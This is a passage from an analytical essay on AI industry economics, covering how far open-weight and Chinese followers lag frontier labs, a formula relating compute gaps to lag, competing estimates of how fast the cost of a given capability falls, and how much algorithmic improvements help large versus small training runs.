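The elasticity of demand for AI may not be above one. Most studies of energy find that the rebound is too weak to raise total consumption. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, while the price of computation collapsed, but the share then fell even though prices kept falling. Saturation is a plausible explanation, since someone who owns a good phone has little use for a second one. Epoch AI expects AI to be different if it can replace human labour, because wages make up about 60% of American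 GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

The record so far supports the rebound argument, in which efficiency gains lead to more spending. Compute spending on AI rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year. Spending might have grown without these gains, but the record does rule out the simple view that efficiency replaces investment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in inference, where use grows faster than unit costs fall.

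Training methods that work at large scale also make the next, bigger run more rewarding. Epoch AI thinks this is true of the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, so DeepSeek, a follower, may have given the leaders more reason to spend by publishing them. Distillation is different because it mostly produces an access effect, helping more developers reach capabilities that already exist.

A rebound enlarges the market, but it widens the gap only if the biggest spenders capture most of the new demand, and they have. Stan reports Rhodium figures showing that all of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. That revenue helps OpenAI and Anthropic pay for more compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years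 to capacity from Amazon, and that OpenAI had told investors its own capacity was its competitive advantage.

### The newest models stay expensive

Falling prices apply to a fixed level of capability. Leicht stresses in *Cut Off* that they don't show what the newest capabilities will cost. He gives the example of Mythos, a model strong in cybersecurity that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Abilities like those of Mythos may be cheap a year later, but its successor could still cost more than Mythos did. Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, similarly told investors that the price of the same level of intelligence will keep falling while models that make new tasks possible keep their pricing power, according to 吕 (2026) in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变*.

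Leicht also expects access to become scarcer. Every additional user of a large model needs chips, so a developer without enough of them has to choose its customers. There are signs of such a shortage. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) described heavy users reaching their limits after a few prompts. The price of renting an hour of chip time had risen about 30% by May. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and $5 billion of that covered short-term commitments that cost considerably more than long contracts for similar capacity, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

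Leicht's other reason is security. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected companies so they could repair weaknesses in their software first, and OpenAI restricted a comparable model. He expects governments to encourage such limits and developers to tighten them further to prevent distillation. This would hurt followers, since they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. Distillation helps followers more than any other factor Ho considers, and it is the only one that leaders can partly block.

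Leicht's claim that frontier capabilities grow more expensive every month is too strong. The September 2026 price cuts, for instance, included OpenAI's offers to its largest business customers. Leicht also expects most restricted models to reach everyone within months, though perhaps with tight limits on use. That delay would put followers further behind, but not permanently.

### Whether the compute-poor will stay poor

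The case above depends on today's followers remaining short of compute, and some of them have started to raise a great deal of money. 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026) gives Rhodium's totals for the money raised by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which were about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) cites a widely shared record of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) within half a year, more than Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025. DeepSeek and Zhipu are also building data centres that will draw around a gigawatt, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters, the most of any Chinese open-weight model at the time.

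But the leaders have advanced too. DeepSeek's $7.5 billion would have covered less than three months of Anthropic's compute in late 2026. In November, Liang said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." China's STAR 50, an index of technology shares, had fallen 43% since late July, which makes it harder to raise more money. Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going mostly to chips rather than frontier developers. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but he is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips of its own. Leaders may also gain from using their best models in their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

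The leaders' growth has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can only grow as fast as the industry, unless AI speeds up the economy enough to pay for faster construction.

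Money could run short sooner. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss even though revenue reached $17 billion. Compute took 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Faster growth at the top therefore seems more likely than not to last a few more years, but unlikely to last ten.

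Some followers may not try to catch up. Ho suggests that Chinese developers could settle for slightly weaker and much cheaper models, which are in demand. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told *Fortune* that Chinese models did reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost. He said American frontier models were still better at the most complex work.

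## The case that a few lead and many follow a few months behind

Companies that use a cheap Chinese model for routine engineering and an American one for the hardest work have a use for both kinds of developer. On the middle view of AI competition, that arrangement will last. The access effect and the performance effect both operate, so a few companies stay at the frontier and a larger group trails them by a roughly steady interval.

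### Perpetual catch-up

Lambert observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that the gap with closed models is closing, which he considers overblown. By the time open models make a task cheap, the best closed models can do more valuable ones. In February 2026 he thought that open models staying six to nine months behind was by far the most likely outcome. He was surprised that they were even that close, because he had expected the leaders' much larger budgets to widen the gap.

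This arrangement depends on customers who will pay extra for the best model. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), Lambert predicts that people who rely on coding agents always will, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. He expects the frontier to become an oligopoly that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google, much like today's cloud computing market. Open models would do more of the repetitive work, where a business can set up a good enough model once and leave it running.

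The leaders have to keep improving to stay ahead. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that if coding agents stopped improving noticeably, much of the leaders' revenue would depend on habit, customer relationships and better products.

The best model changes often, even if the companies at the top don't. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the longest lead since GPT-4's belonged to OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months. The followers change too. The strongest open-weight models almost always came from Meta, but by early 2026 they came from China. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model in some time. Amazon had closed its main AI laboratory in July, and Lambert's co-host Florian Brand said in *Podcast #21* (2026) that no one had expected the release. The followers as a group stay a steady few months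 behind, but any one company can join or leave that group.

### Three eras of models

SemiAnalysis divided the recent history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era, it averaged scores on typical benchmarks, such as school mathematics for the first and software engineering for the last, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model.

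| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time to match | Average interval between frontier releases | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

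SemiAnalysis emphasises that the time followers take to match leading models halves from one era to the next. But leading developers also released models about twice as often in each era as in the one before. The last column divides the time to match by the time between releases, and it shows followers two or three releases behind in every era. So the halving is good evidence that followers copy faster, but much weaker evidence that the lead is disappearing.

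One forecast based on a shrinking gap has failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a title not meant entirely seriously, the company Doubleword fitted a line to the lag on a popular index and warned that a single benchmark might mislead. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a related index (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Even a lag that is steady on average grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

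### The arithmetic of a steady lag

The formula used so far, which puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute about 20 months behind, assumes fixed budgets. In reality many followers' budgets grow as well. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* every year and the follower always has 1/*k* of it. If the leader has *E* today, then in *t* years the follower will have E × G^t ÷ k. It reaches the leader's present level when G^t equals k, which gives

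lag in years = ln k ÷ ln G

Today's date and the starting compute *E* both drop out, so the lag stays the same for as long as *k* and *G* do.

For the tenfold gap in compute between the compute-rich and the compute-poor, with *G* = 12, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The formula can also be used to calculate *k* from a known lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026, which at *G* = 12 implies that *k* is the cube root of 12, about 2.3.

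The 12 comes from multiplying fourfold growth in compute by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth for the compute that trains frontier language models, but only 2.5-fold for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate for pre-training alone. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year with post-training included, and he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

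| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | G | Lag if k = 10 | k implied by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 14 months | 2.0 |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 2.3 |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 months | 3.7 |

The formula uses the logarithm of *G*, so even a large error in the growth rate changes the lag fairly little. A tenfold gap does not produce a four-month lag at any of these rates.

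Lambert wonders whether the leaders haven't pulled further ahead because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. That could explain a steady gap in scores, since a constant *k* would then produce a constant difference in points, but not a short lag. The formula for the lag compares the dates at which two developers reach the same effective compute, regardless of how well models perform at that level.

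### Why followers are closer than their compute suggests

At *G* = 12, followers would need help worth a factor of about 4.4 to cut their lag from 11 months to four. Distillation might supply most of that help, if Ho's guess about it is right.

Lambert gives distillation less weight than Ho does. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that new restrictions on distillation won't decide the balance of capabilities, while Ho's account suggests that they would matter a good deal. Post-training now consists largely of reinforcement learning in environments, which are simulated tasks that software can check automatically. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. The two explanations are compatible, but it is hard to say how much each contributes, because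 followers rarely publish what they bought or whose outputs they used.

Matching a level that someone else has already reached may also be much easier than the usual estimates imply. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to do so fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. If that rate replaces the threefold figure, a tenfold gap in compute gives a lag of five to seven months, close to what analysts observe. The estimate may already include some of the benefit of distillation, so adding the two together could count that benefit twice.

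Some of the difference probably arises because the lag is usually measured from the date a leader releases a model rather than the date training ends. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. SemiAnalysis suggests that about 114 days may have passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. If a leader holds a model for 114 days and a follower releases its own immediately, a four-month lag behind the public frontier is really a lag of nearly eight months. The implied *k* then rises from 2.3 to about 5.

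Benchmark scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Lambert thinks Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed developers do, and he finds closed models more robust than open models with similar scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable, not just to the model's capability.

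### A premium tier above a mass market

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) compares the AI market to the car market, with closed frontier models as the luxury tier and open models as the mass market. Developers of closed models have to recover their development costs from the minority of customers who need the best models, such as those doing long autonomous tasks, new science or heavily regulated work. Routine coding, drafting and document search go to cheap open models.

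His projection starts from a frontier training run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026. The compute for such a run grows 2.5-fold a year and the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, so the cost of a run nearly doubles annually and reaches $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits that annual decline to 10%, a 2030 run costs $38 billion. Over the same period, the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's capabilities falls from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million, so the ratio between the two costs rises from about 40 to several thousand.

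Under the steady-lag formula, a developer working alone with 1/3,600 of the leader's compute would be more than three years behind. Matsuoka's cheap reproductions are possible only because they start from published weights and distil stronger models. His mass market could therefore have a hundred sellers whose models descend from very few originals. It would also depend on at least one well-funded developer continuing to publish strong models, so it is less secure than one would expect from the low price.

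There is some evidence for two tiers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Anthropic took about 42% of revenue in late May 2026 with about 11% of the tokens, so its tokens sold for roughly six times the average price of everyone else's. Over the same months, models costing less than $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% to 41% of requests. However, OpenRouter's users want to choose between models, so they may be more sensitive to price than most companies.

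The premium tier can last only if its prices don't fall along with those of the mass market. Matsuoka gives a combined probability of 38% to two scenarios in which closed developers keep a lasting premium, and 25% to a crash in which a major laboratory has to refinance or merge. These probabilities are his judgements rather than results of the model, and over five revisions his figure for the crash rose from 15% to 30% and then fell to 25%.

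### What would break the pattern

The lag stays constant only if followers keep receiving the same help, their budgets keep pace and the leaders' advantage in compute doesn't grow.

Leaders could withhold their best models, for the reasons Leicht gives. Lambert also expects these models to reach outside programmers later, though he thinks the effects will take five to ten years to become clear. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their defences against distillation. If followers lost all their present help, the lag in the example would return from four months to 11. Governments can also cut off access. Matsuoka notes that in June an American directive suspended a new frontier model days after its launch. Withholding a model also prevents outsiders from seeing how far ahead the leader is, so the lag behind the public frontier could stay at four months while the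 real lag doubled.

Followers could run out of money. Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. Their large fundraising in 2026 counts against this so far, but the prediction could still come true. If a follower's spending stopped growing while the leader continued at *G* = 12, the follower's lag would grow by nearly five months every year, even with better algorithms and chips that improve by about 49% a year.

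The compute gap could also widen without any follower failing. Epoch AI's Ho weakly guesses that the overall gap hasn't changed much, and that this is why the lag hasn't either. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's only 2.5-fold, the lag would grow by a little over two months a year. If growth slowed for everyone, the lag would lengthen even at the same compute ratio, because a follower would need more time to reach the leader's current level.

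Finally, the leaders may gain an advantage that followers can't buy. Developers can practise coding on the huge amount of public code, but the next targets include accounting, law and healthcare, where much of the data is private. Closed developers also see how customers use their coding agents and can train on that experience. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate. He expects American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead, although he has spent much of 2026 documenting a gap that has not widened.

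## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The lag between leaders and followers depends on how fast costs fall, and the calculations above use rates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Several researchers measured falling costs again in 2026, with results from less than twofold to 13-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to measure. Most of the results also reflect what customers pay to use a capability, which is a poor guide to what a developer must spend to train a model that has it.

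### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score at each date since 2023. The search covered different models and different settings of the same model, since many models can reason for a longer or shorter time before they answer. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

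The cost of a given level of capability fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% every three months (75-fold a year). Two years later, it was falling by 32% every three months (4.7-fold a year). At the initial rate, a new capability gets about four times cheaper in four months, which is roughly how far the best open-weight models trail the leading models. A developer that catches up after four months has to sell at about a quarter of the leader's original price, although it may have caused part of the fall by giving customers an alternative.

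Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They took archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark. For each benchmark they then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln[s ÷ (1 − s)], which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. The regression includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a customer who cares only about score and cost would ignore the rest. Including every model made the estimated decline nearly half as fast.

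They had 93 models for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 19 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, so the programming estimate is much less certain. Like Roodman, they found that the price of high scores fell fastest. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the top group of models and only 1.7-fold for the bottom group. The two studies cover different years and benchmarks, so the difference between 13-fold and 5- to 10-fold is not surprising.

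Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that OpenAI's o3, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question. They put the fall at 725-fold, which works out at about 80-fold a year, so this example reflects the fast early decline rather than the 13-fold average.

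The model released that January was almost certainly o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI (2025) launched o3 itself on 16 April. If the 30-cent figure is for o3, the fall was even faster, taking less than 16 months.

The size of the fall also depends on which price Roodman and Emberson used for Luna. Eighteen months after 31 January 2025 is the end of July 2026, and Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI prices, noted that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July. If they used the reduced price, that cut accounts for a factor of five, and the fall without it would have been about 145-fold.

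Costs don't fall this smoothly on every test. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the report's cost figures for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A follower that budgets for a steady 13-fold decline could wait a year and see little change.

### Better technology, thinner margins and subsidies

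A model's price can fall because the model costs less to run or because its seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and his co-authors separate the two by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. They divided the yearly decline in open-weight prices by the yearly decline in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year. They attribute this to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

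Closed models got cheaper faster than open ones, and one analysis attributes the difference to competition. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, algorithms and hardware together account for a 4.2-fold annual decline, so competition must contribute a further factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 to bring the total to 5- to 10-fold. That contribution can't last. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier working estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, pointed out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress could continue for much longer. It put technical progress at 3-fold to 12-fold a year, depending on the method.

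OpenAI seems to have cut Luna's price mostly because of technical improvements. It credited the cut to GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model in the same family, which found calculations that the company could prepare in advance, skip or run in parallel so that expensive chips spent less time idle.

Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that investors have paid for large losses at AI companies, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies. This is a fair point about the level of prices, but a subsidy that stays a constant share of costs doesn't change how fast prices fall. A company that always charges half its costs lowers its prices as fast as its costs fall. Only a growing subsidy speeds up the decline. To turn a fivefold yearly decline in costs into a 13-fold yearly decline in prices for three years, companies that began by charging their full costs would have to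 end up charging about 6% of them. Anthropic's compute bill, including research, was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with prices that low.

Subsidies and promotions can still distort individual comparisons. Willison noted that Google released two of its Gemini 4 models with prices scheduled to double on 1 December. Anyone who used the launch prices to measure the decline would have overstated it by a factor of two.

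### The whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used the methods of official price statistics to measure how fast prices fell across the whole market. The data include 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. A matched-model index, a standard method that tracks the price of each product from month to month, fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

The matched-model index misses most of the improvement because developers seldom cut the price of an old model. They usually release a better one at a similar price. If a company replaces a model that costs $1 per million tokens with a much more capable one that also costs $1, the index doesn't change.

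Zhu therefore also built a *hedonic* index, which adjusts prices for quality. This involved estimating each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores and then fitting

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

The term δ, which has a separate value for each month, tracks the price of a fixed capability. It fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, which means the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. The first version of the paper reported a fall of 0.73, about a halving each year. Its data ran to August 2026, and Zhu later found that the large drop in that month came from a change in where the prices were collected.

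| What the researchers compared | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Cheapest models at equal performance on three benchmarks | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Part of that fall due to algorithms | April 2024–November 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Posted token prices of all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
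| Posted token price of each existing model | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

One reason for the gap between the top and bottom of the table is that Zhu counts every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses. Zhu checked the effect of popularity for 56 models using 2025 data from OpenRouter. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold in a year when weighted equally and more than 20-fold when weighted by usage. The sample is small and comes from a marketplace whose users compare prices, but it suggests that a simple average understates how much active customers gain from falling prices.

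The timing also differs. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the price lists. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. It ends just as OpenAI cut Luna's price, so it probably misses that cut.

Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell rather slowly. The lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 37% a year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell by 57%. The faster fall at the higher level fits the pattern in the other two studies, but 57% a year is only a 2.3-fold decline. The choice between lowest and average prices therefore can't explain the whole gap.

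### Price per token and cost per answer

Zhu's main index measures the price of a token, while customers mostly want an answer:

cost of an answer = price per token × tokens used

A model that reasons at length before answering can use so many tokens that its answers are no cheaper, even at a lower price per token. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 for a question, and a newer one costs $2 per million but uses 8,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the cost of an answer has risen from 1 cent to 1.6 cents.

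The eightfold increase in the example is realistic. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step before it answers, produced about 5.5 million on the same benchmarks. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 runs on seven benchmarks, finds that the difference can be much larger. The extra tokens helped most on tasks that need a chain of inferences, and less on tasks that mostly test recall.

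Newer models can also reach a given result with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two ways of solving about 27% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so tracking token prices alone would have suggested that the cost was rising. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year overall, the same estimate that Gundlach and his co-authors give.

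Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the revised paper withdraws the first version's result because the data do not establish it. The company Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. Estimates of the change range from a substantial fall to a substantial rise, depending on the method, and none differs reliably from zero. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Roodman and Emberson identified. The estimates therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold decline.

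Reaching a new level of capability, by contrast, has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the latest frontier models on the benchmarks they studied rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. These results are better evidence than price lists for Leicht's argument that the newest capabilities stay expensive.

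A reader of the Epoch AI article, who posts as Mira, pointed out that finishing an open-ended job also involves the cost of failed attempts, software that checks the output and a person who approves it. The measurements above exclude these costs, which probably fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark answer. That would make a cheap model less appealing if it needs closer supervision.

### Leaked test questions

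Benchmark questions sometimes end up in training data, and a model that has seen them can score well without being more capable. If this happens more often with newer models, which are also cheaper, benchmark-based measurements will exaggerate how fast the cost of capability falls.

Zhu tested for leaked questions with ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on a single scale. Nine allowed a comparison between models from different years, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, as expected if questions had leaked. Other differences between the years could produce the same pattern.

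Zhu then removed the six suspect benchmarks and estimated every model's capability again. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline shrank. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, it went from 59% to 32% a year. Zhu's main method, which allows for errors in those estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance. Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly but misstate how much better one is than another, and price comparisons depend on the size of that difference.

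Distillation causes a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general use. It also thinks its March 2025 estimates were unusually vulnerable to leaked questions. Those estimates put the yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed score between 9-fold and 900-fold, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. They also ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

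With these corrections, a 5- to 10-fold drop in cost per year looks like a reasonable estimate for a customer who needs a well-defined ability and will switch to whichever model is cheapest. The 13-fold figure may well be right for benchmark scores, but the abilities those scores are meant to measure probably got cheaper more slowly. A customer who stays with one model gets almost none of the decline.

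### Using a capability and training a model that has it

When using a capability gets cheaper, more people can afford it and a given stock of chips can run more AI agents, but the number of developers stays the same. After OpenAI cut Luna's price, a small firm could buy five times as many answers with the same money, but it was no closer to being able to train Luna. A new lineage appears only when another developer can afford to train its own model, so the number of lineages depends on training costs.

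The price of using a model and the cost of training it can move in opposite directions. Running costs depend heavily on a model's size. A developer can match a larger model's performance by training a small model on much more data, even when this isn't the cheapest way to reach that performance. The small model then costs more to train but less to run. Distillation can also produce a small model that is cheap to run, but only after somebody has paid for the large model it is trained to imitate.

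Cheaper inference reduces training costs a little, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model repeatedly. Lower token prices also help a follower that distils a competitor's model, but tokens were never its main expense. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost $2.5 million at Claude Opus 4.6 prices, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading system from scratch.

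Training costs are harder to measure than prices because the leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Early evidence came from image recognition, where ImageNet training costs fell about 3.8-fold a year between 2017 and 2021, a figure that includes gains from better chips. For language models, the threefold yearly gain in pre-training efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023.

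More recent estimates include post-training and are higher, but very uncertain. Ho's tenfold figure is only a best guess. For MIRI's higher estimate, a researcher took each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, found the least training compute that had reached it by each date, and fitted a line through these points. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. But the lines for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, because only a handful of models determine each one. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and 200-fold.

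MIRI's figure is about catching up, so it doesn't show how quickly the leaders' own methods improve. As with the price estimates, leaked test questions would make newer models look more efficient than they are.

The choice of rate matters a great deal for small developers. Suppose the first model with a certain capability cost $1 billion to train, and chips do 1.3 times as much work per dollar every year. The table shows how long a developer with $10 million must wait before it can train a model with the same capability, assuming that better methods help small budgets as much as large ones. The last column shows how much the price of using the capability falls during that wait, assuming a cautious fivefold drop each year.

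| Yearly growth in training efficiency | Wait until training costs $10 million | Fall in the price of use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | about 230-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | about 18-fold |
| 20-fold | 1.4 years | about 10-fold |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | about 5-fold |

Even at the fastest rate, the small developer waits more than a year to train its model, while its customers can already buy the same capability from someone else. By then, the market price may leave it little chance of earning back the $10 million.

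The table also understates the cost of a new lineage, because it counts only the final training run. If that run takes between 10% and 23% of research compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, a developer planning a $10 million final run needs a research budget of roughly $40 million to $100 million. A follower that copies well can skip some of the experiments but must still pay for the rest, and no price list shows how fast the cost of those experiments is falling.

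## Whether better algorithms help large or small budgets more

Some better methods save proportionally more in big training runs than in small ones. If better methods did so in general, the waiting times in the last table would be longer. But other methods, mostly improvements in training data, seem to help small runs at least as much.

### Measuring what a method saves

Researchers express the value of a training method as its *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 2. More generally, the gain is a function f(C) such that the new method performs as well with C ÷ f(C) operations as the old one does with C. A method is *scale-invariant* if its gain is the same at every C and *scale-dependent* if its gain changes with C, usually growing as C increases.

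An ablation experiment measures the gain from one component of a modern model. Researchers replace it with an older version, train both models, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small Transformer (3.6 million weights), the type of network behind most current language models.

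| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding each word's position (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each processing unit (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of weight adjustments | under 1.05 |

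Multiplying the gains from individual algorithmic changes overstates their combined effect. By that method, four changes made since 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold gain, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit, so measuring the engine's importance this way would exaggerate it.

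The total gain was 7.9-fold, including the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Generous estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, raise it to about 76-fold. But the 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, the source of the threefold yearly figure, put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. That is about 290 times the 76-fold gain from known improvements, an estimate that relies on tests of small models.

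### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in methods that improve with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each. The excess loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain of the Transformer over the LSTM ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

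so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. It was 7.9-fold at the easier of two loss levels they compared and 29-fold at the harder one. Extending the curves gives about 77-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 and, for an early Transformer, 352-fold at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² operations.

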